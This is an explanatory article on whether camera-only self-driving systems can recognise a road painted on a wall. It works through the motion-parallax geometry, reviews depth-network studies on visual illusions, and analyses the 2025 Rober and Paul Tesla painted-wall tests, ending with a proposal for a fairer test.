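2. **How serious are phantoms?** A projected pedestrian or a picture on a billboard might make a car brake for nothing, but perhaps only under conditions that seldom occur outside a test.
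3. **Can something deceive lidar too?** Lidar is a remedy for illusions only if glass, mirrors or deliberate interference do not simply replace one kind of mistake with another.
4. **Does a second kind of sensor help?** Dolgov expects the combined view to be better than any single one, while Musk expects the sensors to contradict each other.
5. **Do illusions matter on real roads?** A weakness that testers can demonstrate with a painted wall may cause very few crashes, or it may be a sign of more common failures.

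## Can a camera system tell that a painted road is flat?

A single photograph can't always distinguish a painted road from a real one, because a perfectly matched painting gives the camera the same pixels. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, using a real corridor, its reflection in a mirror and its picture on a screen. All three produced the same first image, to within a tiny fraction of a pixel, and a classifier given only that image did no better than chance at telling them apart. But a car on the road is moving, so its next image depends on what is really ahead.

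### What half a second of driving reveals

People and many animals judge depth from motion parallax, the way near things appear to shift more than far ones as the viewer moves. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) gives the example of a cat swaying its head before it pounces.

Suppose a car is driving at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) toward a wall 50 m away. Its camera is 1.4 m above the road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The painting on the wall includes a mark, perhaps the end of a lane line, that looks 100 m away. A real mark at 100 m on a flat road would appear 2,000 × 1.4 / 100 = 28 pixels below the horizon, so the painter puts the false one at the same place in the view. For anything that stands still while the car drives straight toward the horizon:

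new position = old position × old distance / (old distance − distance traveled)

Positions are in pixels from the point the car is heading toward. After half a second the car has moved 8.9 m, and a real mark that started 100 m away would be 28 × 100 / 91.1 = 30.7 pixels below the horizon. The painted mark started only 50 m away, so it is at 28 × 50 / 41.1 = 34.1 pixels. The table also includes a more distant wall and a faster car.

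| | 40 mph, wall at 50 m | 40 mph, wall at 100 m | 70 mph, wall at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the mark seems to be | 100 m | 200 m | 200 m |
| Starting position | 28 pixels | 14 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Real mark after half a second | 30.7 pixels | 14.7 pixels | 15.2 pixels |
| Painted mark after half a second | 34.1 pixels | 15.4 pixels | 16.6 pixels |
| Distance left to the wall | 41 m | 91 m | 84 m |
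| Braking distance at 7 m/s² | 23 m | 23 m | 70 m |

When the wall is 50 m away, the difference is a little over 3 pixels, far more than the 0.2-pixel error that NODAR's engineers assume for good matching. The car then has 41 m left and needs 23 m to brake, which leaves about a second for the software and brakes to react. When the wall is 100 m away, the difference is only 0.7 pixels, but a car at 40 mph has time to get closer and measure again. At 70 mph, the difference at 100 m is still only 1.4 pixels, and the car has less than half a second to spare.

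Roads are rarely smooth enough for such a clean comparison. A bump that tips the camera by a tenth of a degree moves the image by 3.5 pixels, as much as the difference in the first case. Software can correct for this shift because everything in the image moves together, but the correction requires a reference, such as the real horizon beside the wall.

Lane markings near the horizon are also the hardest part of the picture to check. Everything on the wall grows by the same 22 percent in that half second, whereas in a real scene near things grow quickly and distant ones hardly at all. Suppose the edge of a painted hill is 2.5 m to the side of the car's path. It moves from 100 to 122 pixels from the heading point, while the edge of a real hill several kilometers away would stay at 100. Even with the wall at 100 m, the painted edge moves by 5 pixels. A camera system that compared frames carefully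 would therefore have good evidence of the wall in time to stop from 40 mph, provided the picture had enough detail away from its center.

### Viewpoint, edges and lighting

A painting has the correct perspective from only one viewpoint. If it was designed for a camera in the middle of the lane and the car is 1 m to one side, then from 50 m away the painted lane lines converge 40 pixels from where real ones would. From 25 m away the error is 80 pixels, and the road seems to bend at the foot of the wall. A picture designed for a camera 1.2 m above the road also has its horizon 8 pixels too low for a camera at 1.4 m, from 50 m away.

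A car that stays on the painter's line at the right height gets no such warning. The straight edges of the painted road keep meeting the real ones all the way to the wall, because enlarging a picture about the point where its lines converge doesn't change their directions. This is a problem because a car normally drives down the middle of its lane, and so may stay on that line.

The borders of a wall painted to look like a road may reveal that it is flat, because painted hills stop abruptly there or fail to line up with real ones. The wall may also cast a shadow on the road at its foot. Painted shadows don't move with the sun, and a wall facing away from the sun looks dark even if the picture shows a sunny road. At night, headlights illuminate the parts of the painted road that look near and far almost equally, whereas a real road gets dimmer with distance.

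A single image can contain all these signs, so a still photograph of a painted wall is often less ambiguous than the identical images in Karim's simulation. But the signs depend on the quality of the painting and the time of day, since a careful painter can match the colors for a particular hour and hide the borders behind trees. However good the painting is, it will still expand in the camera's view as a flat surface does when the car approaches.

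### Learned cues and measured geometry

A painted wall can give a camera system conflicting evidence about depth. A single-image depth network relies on learned cues, such as converging lines. Stereo and motion methods calculate depth from measured geometry, regardless of what the surface depicts.

Yao and colleagues collected illusion scenes that allow a direct comparison, though most of the scenes are for training. The real test set has 617 frames from 72 scenes and covers only the paintings, printed pictures and screens. A stereo camera took the images, and a lidar-based depth camera supplied the true distances. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity, the shift between the left and right images, was off by more than two pixels.

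The researchers tested Depth Anything V2, a widely used network that estimates depth from one image; VGGT, which estimates depth and camera positions together from several views of a scene; and RAFT-Stereo, which matches points between a stereo pair. They also ran all three on Booster, an existing collection of scenes with many shiny and transparent objects.

| Network | Wrong pixels on paintings, pictures and screens | Wrong pixels on transparent surfaces in Booster | Wrong pixels on other surfaces in Booster |
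|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 61% | 78% | 47% |
| VGGT (several views) | 53% | 72% | 32% |
| RAFT-Stereo (stereo pair) | 24% | 68% | 13% |

Stereo does well on pictures because both lenses record the same ink on the same surface. For the truck-mounted pair described earlier, a mark on a wall 50 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels, even if it is painted to look 100 m away. A real mark at 100 m would have a disparity of 6 pixels. Stereo's advantage is even clearer for large errors. Only 3 percent of RAFT-Stereo's pixels were more than five pixels wrong, compared with 31 percent for Depth Anything V2 and 37 percent for VGGT.

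These figures make the single-image network's errors sound worse than they are. Depth Anything V2 gives relative depth, so its estimates had to be scaled to the true distances before scoring. After scaling, 93 percent of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the right distance, compared with 78 percent for VGGT and 99 percent for RAFT-Stereo. Making a printed picture seem slightly deeper than the paper is a much smaller error than making a wall seem like 50 m of open road. Karim and colleagues used a different test on the same collection. They counted a network as fooled if its typical error was larger inside the picture than outside it, and 12 networks were fooled on 33 percent of the images.

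Stereo fails on glass because the pane and whatever is behind it lie in the same direction. The lenses mostly record light from behind the pane, so matching that light gives the distance to the surface behind the glass. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) points out that a network with one depth value per pixel cannot report both surfaces, whichever one it was trained to report. Motion doesn't solve this problem, because in the basic model of glass that Karim and colleagues used, a scene behind a clear pane moves in the image exactly as it would without the pane. Mirrors cause a similar error, and they also produce false readings in depth sensors that time light, as *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains.

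Yao and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. Their system computes one depth map from a single image and another from stereo, then uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, to help decide which map to trust in each part of the image. This reduced the share of wrong pixels on transparent surfaces to 57 percent. On paintings, pictures and screens, 27 percent of pixels were wrong, slightly more than with RAFT-Stereo alone, even though they had trained their system on illusions.

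General knowledge from a language model therefore helps somewhat with glass, but there is little reason to expect it to replace measurement on a painted wall, because such models can rely on the same picture cues. *CueClash* (2026) examined photographs in which the object lower in the frame was farther away, the reverse of the usual pattern on flat ground. These photographs made up 15 percent of the depth questions in a standard test but accounted for 60 to 82 percent of the errors by leading models. The same models got nearly all of a small set of simple rendered scenes right, so the trouble may come from photographs where it is hard to see what the objects are resting on.

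### When the surroundings are missing

In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) objected that Yao's tests used tabletop objects and indoor walls. They collected 468 photographs of real illusions, including chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements. About 80 percent are outdoors, 40 percent show pictures on walkways, and 8 percent show billboards or similar advertisements. They cropped each photograph in four ways, keeping the illusion but removing much of its surroundings.

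In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly showed a decorated stretch of road as flat when it had the whole street scene. When the image was cropped to that stretch, the network produced large obstacles that did not exist. Every version of Depth Anything that Nguyen and colleagues plotted tended to produce more false structure in crops than in full scenes. The network had apparently relied more on the curbs, buildings and horizon than on the road surface to identify the road as flat.

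A car's camera can lose sight of the surroundings in the same way. A wall 5 m wide takes up 200 pixels of the image's width at 50 m and 1,000 pixels at 10 m. A camera with a long lens, which carmakers use to see far ahead, has a narrower view, so it loses the surroundings sooner. The evidence from motion becomes stronger as the wall gets closer, so a system that used motion would gain that evidence as it lost the evidence from the surroundings.

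Nguyen and colleagues had no measured distances for their photographs, so they devised a score for invented structure. It measures how sharply the estimated depth bends inside the outlined illusion and adds up the strongest tenth of these bends, in the full image and in the crop. A flat surface should score close to zero, even if tilted. To check the score, they used an image editor to remove the illusions from four scenes. The originals scored about 861 and the edited versions about 54, or at most 65 with added noise. The score evidently responds to illusions and not just to noise, though four scenes are a small sample.

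The large version of Depth Anything V2 is more capable than its predecessor but was easier to fool. It scored 995 on the full collection, where higher is worse, and its predecessor scored 495. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the newer network draws finer detail, including detail that isn't there.

The score is less suited to a road painted on a wall. If a network's depth map showed the wall as a smooth, level road, the map would have few sharp bends and could score well while missing the obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues noticed a related problem with a version of Depth Anything V2 trained for outdoor scenes. The model sometimes filled an illusion with a smooth patch, which improved its score without recovering the real surface.

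They then tried to correct the large version of Depth Anything V2 by freezing the original network and training about 4 million added values, roughly 1 percent of its size. Training penalized bends in the estimated depth inside the illusions and pulled the depth there toward flat surfaces fitted to the area just outside. Elsewhere in the image, it kept the new network's depth estimates close to the original's. One pass through the training images reduced the score from 995 to 59.

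Yao's frames are a better test because they have measured distances and the retrained network had not trained on them. It got 27 percent of their pixels wrong, down from 61 percent and close to RAFT-Stereo's 24 percent. A single-image network can therefore learn to recognize many pictures as pictures. The measurement still used true distances, which a car on the road does not have, to set the overall scale.

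Retraining also carries a risk for driving, because a network that learns to flatten pictures may flatten real objects too, trading false obstacles for missed ones. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserved the rest of the scene, the illusions shrank even further but the network distorted real objects. A cruder method, retraining the whole image-reading part of the network, brought the score down to 28. But on a separate test of which of two points is closer, that network was right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the careful version. Nguyen and colleagues did not test potholes, curbs or speed bumps, which are small real structures that a car must not flatten. The remaining failures included a realistic picture seen from far away, which is how a car would first see a well-painted wall.

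### Networks that compare several views

VGGT's poor result on Yao's frames is puzzling because the network can compare views, and comparing them gives the correct answer. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of VGGT and two similar networks to find out whether they measure geometry or rely on what scenes usually look like.

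Bratulić and colleagues found that the networks do both. When two cameras view the same scene, a point in one image can lie only along a certain line in the other. The networks weren't trained to report this relation, but the researchers could read it from their inner layers with a small added network. They also found the parts of each network that match points between views. The geometry collapsed when they switched those parts off, while switching off random parts in early or late layers of VGGT made little difference, so the networks' geometry depends on this matching.

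Then they covered patches of one image in white, leaving nothing there to match. About half of the parts of VGGT that had matched those patches still pointed to the right place, because VGGT was filling in the missing points from learned patterns. This is useful when a lamp post blocks the view, but it can also override evidence in the image or add evidence that isn't there. On a set of indoor scenes, *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) found that even the best matching parts of VGGT and the newer Depth Anything 3 picked the correct point for only about 40 percent of patches.

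Yao and colleagues attribute VGGT's errors to a strong bias toward single-image cues. Bratulić's experiments make this explanation plausible, although they did not use illusions. A network can contain the geometry that would show that a painted road is flat and still give more weight to how the road looks.

Karim and colleagues' method takes one image and a network's depth estimate for it, then considers two explanations: either the estimated depths are right, or the region is a flat panel. It predicts how each point would move under each explanation and checks which prediction better fits a second photograph. The depth network never processes the second photograph, so it can't bias the new evidence toward its first estimate. If the available camera movements can't separate the explanations, the method gives no answer. In simulation, without the option to abstain, the method gave confident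 answers on 76 percent of the scenes that no available movement could resolve.

On real scenes from Yao's collection, a single camera movement reduced the typical distance error of 12 depth networks by 31.5 percent. This modest gain is the most direct evidence that motion can correct a network misled by a picture. The conditions were easier than on a road, because the scenes stood still and people had already outlined the pictures. The method also assumed that each panel was flush with the surface around it, like a poster on a wall. Karim and colleagues warn that it can misplace a panel standing in front of its background, and a wall across a road is such a panel. A car would need to find the suspicious region without human help and consider a wall at any distance.

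### How people respond to painted depth

Musk's case for cameras depends on a comparison with human drivers, but people are also fooled by painted depth. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain that the brain infers depth from many of the same cues as a depth network. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars drawn between converging railway lines seem to have different lengths. Some roads that run downhill appear to run uphill. Traffic engineers use such effects to slow drivers down, with converging road markings that make them feel they are going faster.

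Networks trained only to recognize objects in photographs respond to classic illusions of brightness and size in some of the same ways people do. Yang and colleagues suggest that both brains and networks learn shortcuts that work in ordinary scenes. But tiny changes to pixels can mislead a network without affecting a person. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen also wrongly classified a drawing as an illusion when one of its arcs really was longer than the other, presumably because the drawing resembled a famous illusion in which the arcs are equal.

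A driver has more evidence than someone looking at a drawing. Two eyes and a moving car provide geometric measurements, and experience gives the driver reason to suspect a road that runs into a cliff. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares the training of networks like VGGT to the information people get from stereo vision, touch and their own movement. As its title states, such networks can reach human level at judging three-dimensional shape. This supports the idea that cameras can capture what human depth perception needs. It doesn't show that either people or networks would recognize a painted wall in time, because judging an object's shape is a different task from rejecting a convincing picture. The human comparison does set a minimum standard, since a car that judged a wall only by its appearance in one frame would be using less visual evidence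 than its passengers.

### Video models and complete driving systems

Depth Anything V2's error rate on Yao's frames does not predict how often a Tesla would hit a painted wall. A driving network receives video from several cameras, so it has evidence from motion that a single-image network lacks. It also outputs steering and acceleration, and it might brake for something odd without an accurate depth map. But the network may not use the video to check whether a surface is flat. Ordinary driving contains almost no painted walls, so training does little to make the network rely on motion over appearance when the two conflict.

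Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of illusions on driving software in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. They used a driving simulator to add shadows, tire marks, road repairs, reflections and similar effects to 94 scenes. Seven lane-detection networks, which work on single images, lost an average of 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. Shadows caused the largest drop, at 7.2 points. The team also asked four vision-language driving models questions about six-frame video clips. The models' average score fell by 2.0 points, and by only 0.6 for shadows. The two drops are not comparable, because the first score measures the position of lane lines and the second measures the quality of written answers, so these results don't show whether video makes a system harder to fool.

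In other runs the software drove the simulated car. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works in many ordinary cars, followed tire marks into a wall. LMDrive, a research system, drifted more than 28.5 cm sideways from its proper line within 2.5 seconds in 77.5 percent of runs with illusions and 11.25 percent of runs without them. LMDrive was built to use lidar as well as cameras, so relying on cameras alone cannot explain its failures. Zhang and colleagues also drove a small robot car with one camera around a tabletop road. It completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions but only 9 of 40 with misleading shadows and surface patches.

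These experiments show that a misleading surface can change what a car does, not just its depth map, but they provide much less evidence about painted walls. A tire mark lies on the road where a lane line would be, so it moves through the video as a lane line does. The system therefore can't distinguish the two by comparing frames and has to recognize the mark by its appearance. A road painted on a wall, however, moves differently in the video from a real road. Some of Zhang's other cases, such as glare or vehicles covering the lane lines, were not illusions.

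The same limitation applies to *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), which looked for road markings that would make a mapping network called MapTR miss a road edge or add a false one. The researchers drew two of these markings in chalk on a closed road and filmed them with a camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3. They did not test Tesla's own software. In footage of ordinary driving from the same camera, they also found frames in which MapTR missed road edges near strong shadows.

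Video can help an illusion work. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on an object that looks different from different angles. In a simulated case, the software's estimate of the object's position shifted by 0.31 m, then 0.63 m, then 0.91 m as the car drove past. The object seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard. Software that checks only whether an object moves smoothly from frame to frame would accept this false movement because it was smooth. A check against measured geometry would be more likely to catch it, and the paper lists physical consistency checks and sensor fusion among the possible defenses. The pattern was a deliberate attack on particular software, so the result is weak evidence of how often a similar error would happen by accident.

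None of these studies showed an upright picture of a road to a driving network that received video. The public wall tests of 2025 did this with complete cars.

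## The painted-wall tests of 2025 and what they show

On March 15, 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with more than 65 million YouTube subscribers, released a video called "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?" In it, a Tesla on Autopilot drives through a foam wall with a picture of the road on it, while a car with lidar stops in front of the wall. Many viewers accused Rober of faking the result. Within a week, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Paul's older Tesla did not stop for the wall either, but a newer one did.

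### Six tests and two cars

Rober owned the Tesla, a Model Y, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall*. The lidar maker Luminar supplied the other car. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* calls it a Volvo EX90, but Glon (2025), in *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test*, and George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*, identify it as a Lexus. Glon describes it as a prototype based on the RX, an ordinary SUV.

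Rober ran six tests, each with a child-sized dummy. In the last one the dummy stood behind the wall, according to Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point*. Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test* reports these results:

| Test | Tesla on Autopilot | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dummy standing in the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2. Dummy running into the road | Stopped | Stopped |
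| 3. Dummy in fog | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
| 4. Dummy in heavy rain | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
| 5. Dummy in front of bright lights | Stopped | Stopped |
| 6. Wall with a picture of the road | Drove through the wall | Stopped |

Only the painted wall in Rober's tests was a visual illusion, while the fog and rain degraded the camera's images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an inquiry by the US road-safety regulator, shows that degraded images also matter on real roads. Electrek thought Rober's fog and rain were much heavier than drivers usually encounter, and that cameras might have coped with lighter weather. It was also impressed that the Tesla stopped in front of the bright lights, a hard test for a camera.

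The wall stretched across the whole road in clear daylight, and Glon thought it blended in surprisingly well with the landscape. Rober accelerated the Tesla to about 40 mph and switched on Autopilot. The car went through the foam, as he put it, "without even a slight tap on the brakes." The Lexus slowed down and stopped.

In Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, Rober explains that lidar detects the wall "without seeing the image at all." Lidar works by timing laser pulses, so the Lexus behaved as expected. Rober believes people would notice small flaws in the picture and brake. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, thinks the same test could well fool some human drivers. Neither tried it on drivers who didn't know about the wall, so the video can't show whether Autopilot did worse than a person would have.

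### Was Autopilot driving?

Some viewers thought Autopilot had never been on, because shots of the car's screen lacked the colored lines that appear when it is active. On March 17 Rober posted an 18-second clip of the crash. Hawkins, in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, writes that the clip shows Autopilot engaged a few seconds before impact.

The clip also shows Autopilot switching off just before the car reaches the wall. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath accused Rober of disengaging it himself. Rober replied that he didn't know why it had disengaged "17 frames before hitting the wall", but that his feet had not touched the brake or accelerator. His reply doesn't rule out that he moved the steering wheel, as some critics thought he had.

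Seventeen frames before impact, the car was already too close to the wall to stop. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 10 m in that time, but it needs about 23 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Braking that hard over the last 10 m would have slowed it only to about 30 mph. At 24 frames per second, the car would have been about 13 m away, still much too close to stop.

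Autopilot had behaved this way before. Hawkins cites a 2022 investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles. In 16 of those crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. NHTSA found no evidence that Tesla designed it to do so to avoid blame, as some people suspect. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so Rober's would count.

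A better objection is that Rober switched Autopilot on too late. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails*, which is strongly on Tesla's side, argues that even a newer Tesla would have hit the wall if its driver had accelerated to 40 mph and engaged the system at the last moment. If "a few seconds" means three, the car was about 54 m away, which left 1.7 seconds to detect the wall and start braking in time to stop. If it means two, the car had less than a second. Rober should have given the exact distance, which would have settled the matter.

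Tesla Oracle also complains that he did not give the car's model year or software version. Without them, nobody can tell which generation of Tesla's computer and cameras failed. The generation turned out to matter a good deal when Paul tested two of them.

### Other objections to Rober's video

The most common complaint was that Rober tested Autopilot, not FSD, in a video whose title referred to self-driving cars. A critic quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) said that FSD "would have likely performed much better." Tesla North says Rober explained the difference only briefly, nine minutes into the video. Electrek replies that he named Autopilot in the first line, and that many more Teslas have Autopilot than FSD. The title was still misleading, because both systems required a human driver to supervise them.

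Hawkins defends testing Autopilot rather than FSD by saying that both use the same cameras. That is a fair answer if the question is what the cameras recorded. But Elluswamy's case rests on better software, so a test of Autopilot, the simpler system, could not refute it.

Other viewers noticed that the Tesla was going 39 mph when Autopilot came on in the original video and 42 mph in the later clip. They concluded that Rober had filmed several takes, and he confirmed that he had used different ones, according to Electrek. Hawkins finds it unsurprising that a YouTube video would use more than one take. Multiple takes don't make the crash any less real, but the 18-second clip doesn't show how many times the car approached the wall or whether it ever stopped.

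The hole in the wall also looked suspicious because it had the jagged outline of a cartoon crash. Hawkins and the car site The Autopian both concluded that the crew had cut the outline beforehand. Rober's team evidently expected, or at least hoped for, a crash. If the cuts were visible from the car, though, they would have given the cameras an extra clue that the road was a picture.

Luminar's part in the video is a more serious problem. Rober's notes say the company lent him the car and that "no compensation was given," but Luminar still gained from the video. Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla* reports that the company posted links to the video the day it came out and that its shares rose 27 percent on March 17. Hawkins adds that Luminar promoted the video on its website and later removed it.

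This conflict of interest mostly affects how far to trust the Lexus result. The Tesla belonged to Rober, and other owners could repeat the tests with theirs. The Lexus was a prototype supplied by a company that wanted it to succeed, and Singh could describe its software only as some sort of basic autonomy or safety program. Because the right response in all six tests was to stop, they could not show whether either car also braked for harmless objects. A car programmed to brake for any large echo ahead would have passed every test, even if it braked unnecessarily too often to be usable.

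Rober also used one Tesla to represent all cars with cameras and no lidar. The Autopian argues that almost any of them, including those from Ford, Lexus and Cadillac, would have done just as badly, and Glon suspects that many would have failed. These are reasonable guesses, but each company trains its own network on its own data, and many cars also have radar. The foam wall would have been a poor test of radar because polystyrene foam lets most radio waves through, so a radar that missed it might still detect a brick wall.

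Rober said that "Tesla's optical camera system would absolutely smash through a fake wall," but he had shown this for only one Tesla. Five days later, Paul showed another Tesla that did not drive through a fake wall.

### Kyle Paul's two repeats

Paul had worked with Teslas in the collision industry for nearly a decade and expected FSD to stop for the painted wall. Tesla North's *Tesla's FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025) says he was disappointed when his 2022 Model Y did not. The car was running FSD 12.5.4.2 on Hardware 3, the older generation of Tesla's driving computer and cameras.

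Paul tested FSD on a closed course, against a wall printed with a picture of the road. Dnistran (2025) points out in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* that a truck held the wall up from behind, so driving through it would have wrecked the car. Paul therefore had to brake whenever the car didn't. MotorBiscuit reports that he braked from around 40 mph on the first run. On the next run, he let the car drive itself for a while before it reached the wall, and again he had to brake. That run weakens the objection that FSD was engaged too late, since it had been in control for longer and still did not respond.

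Paul's braking leaves some doubt about what the car would have done a moment later, but its screen showed no wall until the car was almost touching the picture. As he crept forward, Paul said the car was "starting to see its own shadow on the wall" (Tangermann, *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*). According to Carscoops, Rober suggested that ultrasonic parking sensors, not the driving system, had detected the wall at that point. This is plausible if the car had those sensors, which Tesla stopped fitting during 2022.

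Paul then borrowed a 2025 Cybertruck, Tesla's electric pickup, with Hardware 4 and FSD 13.2.8. The wall appeared early on the truck's screen, and the truck stopped smoothly on every run.

In a second test, Paul compared two Model Ys. *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the newer one stopped every time. With the older one, Paul braked on the first run, and on the second the car did not detect the wall until it was within a foot of hitting it. His braking had left it unclear whether the car would have stopped on its own, but on the third run he kept his foot off the brake and the car drove through the wall.

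| Test | Car | Hardware | FSD version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2022 Model Y | 3 | 12.5.4.2 | Paul had to brake on every run |
| First | 2025 Cybertruck | 4 | 13.2.8 | Stopped on every run |
| Second | 2022 Model Y | 3 | 12.6.1 | Failed three runs; drove through the wall on the last |
| Second | 2024 Model Y | 4 | 13 | Stopped on every run |

The older cars' failures show that using FSD instead of Autopilot was not enough by itself to make a car stop for Rober's wall. According to Shop4Tesla, an accessory seller's blog, Rober later called the difference between Autopilot and FSD "insignificant". He seems to have been right about FSD 12 on the older hardware, at least in this test, but he was wrong about FSD 13 on newer cars.

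The newer cars' success matters more for the wider argument because it shows that a camera-only car can stop for a picture of a road at ordinary speeds, so lidar is not strictly necessary for the task. This supports Elluswamy's claim that the images contain enough information, though only for the wall Paul built. TechYes' *People keep putting fake walls in front of Teslas* describes that wall as less convincing than Rober's. A newer Tesla might therefore still hit a more convincing picture, and the older Tesla's failure looks worse because its wall was easier to detect.

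### Why the newer Teslas stopped

Paul's first test changed almost everything at once. The Cybertruck is a different shape from the Model Y, and its windshield camera probably sits higher, which would put the picture's horizon at the wrong height for the camera. The Cybertruck also had sharper cameras, a faster computer and newer software.

The light also changed. Paul filmed the Cybertruck in the evening, but the picture on the wall still had daytime colors. According to KOC, a Taiwanese technology site, critics said the approaching dusk made the wall stand out from its background, and Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions the same complaint. That might have made the wall easier for a person or a neural network to detect.

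The second test compared two Model Ys, which removed the difference in body shape and most of the difference in camera height. The older car also had newer software than in the first test. Notebookcheck describes this software as the latest version for that hardware, although Tesla Oracle had already mentioned version 12.6.3. If the light was similar for both cars, the improvement came from the cameras, the computer, the software or some combination.

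Singh thinks the cameras may have made the difference, because FSD 13 can process their video at full resolution. The geometry of the approach makes this plausible. In the earlier example of a wall 50 m away, after half a second of driving, a painted mark appeared a little over 3 pixels from where a real one would. With twice as many pixels across the same view, the gap is almost 7 pixels, which is easier to distinguish from the car's shaking.

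But the newer network may not have used motion. It could have detected the edge of the wall, a mismatch in color or the truck behind the wall. If the edges were well hidden and the colors matched, a car that measures how the picture expands as it approaches should still stop, but one that relies on flaws in the picture might drive straight through. Paul's videos don't show which method the car used, and Tesla has not published an explanation.

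### Earlier demonstrations and newer software

Companies and campaigners had staged tests against Teslas well before Rober did. Hawkins notes that Luminar had run comparisons to show the advantages of lidar, and Glon recalls that in 2022 a Model Y failed to detect a dummy standing in a road at night. In August 2022 Dan O'Dowd's campaign group, the Dawn Project, ran a television advertisement showing a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla's lawyers ordered O'Dowd to take the video down, and he refused. Like Luminar, O'Dowd had a business interest in the subject, because he heads Green Hills Software, which supplies the car industry.

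These earlier tests used solid dummies in the road, with no picture to disguise them. They provide evidence about missed obstacles in general, but little about painted walls.

Tesla has since released newer software, including a 2026 update for cars with Hardware 4 described in S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. There seems to be no well-documented public wall test of FSD 14 or later, or of the many Chinese cars with driver assistance, some of which have lidar. Although version 13 passed, version 14 might not, because retraining a network can make it worse at some things. Tesla Oracle reported that some owners noticed regressions in version 14.3.1.

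The test results may apply more to cars with Hardware 3, which are still on the road, than to Tesla's current taxis. According to Tesla Oracle, Musk told investors in early 2026 that Hardware 3 cars would not be able to drive unsupervised. He was talking about driving in general, so his statement does not show that the painted-wall tests revealed the limitation he had in mind.

### What a few runs can prove

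Rober and Paul showed that a particular car with particular software can hit a painted wall, and that a camera-only car can stop for one. Critics who dismiss the videos as mere entertainment overlook that a single clear crash or stop is enough to prove that outcome possible.

A few runs give little information about how often a car fails. A car that fails 63 percent of the time would still stop every time in about one in 20 sets of three runs, so three stops out of three leave room for a very unreliable car. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need 59 stops in a row. Those runs would also have to be independent, but runs against the same wall on the same afternoon share the same light and the same flaws in the picture.

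A comparison needs fewer runs if the difference is large. If two equally good cars each made three runs and three of the six runs failed, all three failures would fall on the older car only one time in 20. Paul found this pattern in both of his tests, so the newer Teslas were probably better at stopping for his wall, though this calculation doesn't explain why.

A painted-wall test cannot show which design is safer overall. A car that stops for every painted wall may be worse at detecting cyclists, whom drivers meet far more often. Hacking Academia's *Camera versus LiDaR*, by a robotics researcher who has worked with both sensors, says that people should judge a sensor together with the driving system that uses it. Rober compared one company's cameras and software with another's lidar and software, so the sensors alone may not account for the difference he found. The physics of lidar makes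 it a likely explanation for why the Lexus stopped at the wall, but the test alone does not prove it.

### A fairer wall test

A fairer test would start with control runs against a plain wall, which are surprisingly absent from the published accounts of Rober's and Paul's wall tests. If the older Model Y had also hit a plain wall, the illusion would not have been the cause, and the car might have been bad at detecting large flat objects.

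| What the car meets | Right response | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wall with a picture of the road | Stop | The car misses the wall, for whatever reason |
| Same wall with a brick pattern | Stop | The picture of the road is not the main problem |
| Open road | Keep driving | The car brakes for nothing |
| Open road with the truck and crew beside it | Keep driving | The car reacts to the test equipment |

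The last two rows would also show whether a lidar car passes by stopping too readily.

Each car should approach from the same distance at the same speed, with its driving system already on. The testers should alternate the cars from run to run, so a change in the light affects all of them equally, and measure the light each time. They should adjust the picture to each car's camera height. A soft wall with nothing solid behind it would let the driver stay off the brake, and a backing that reflects radio waves would make the test fair to cars that use radar.

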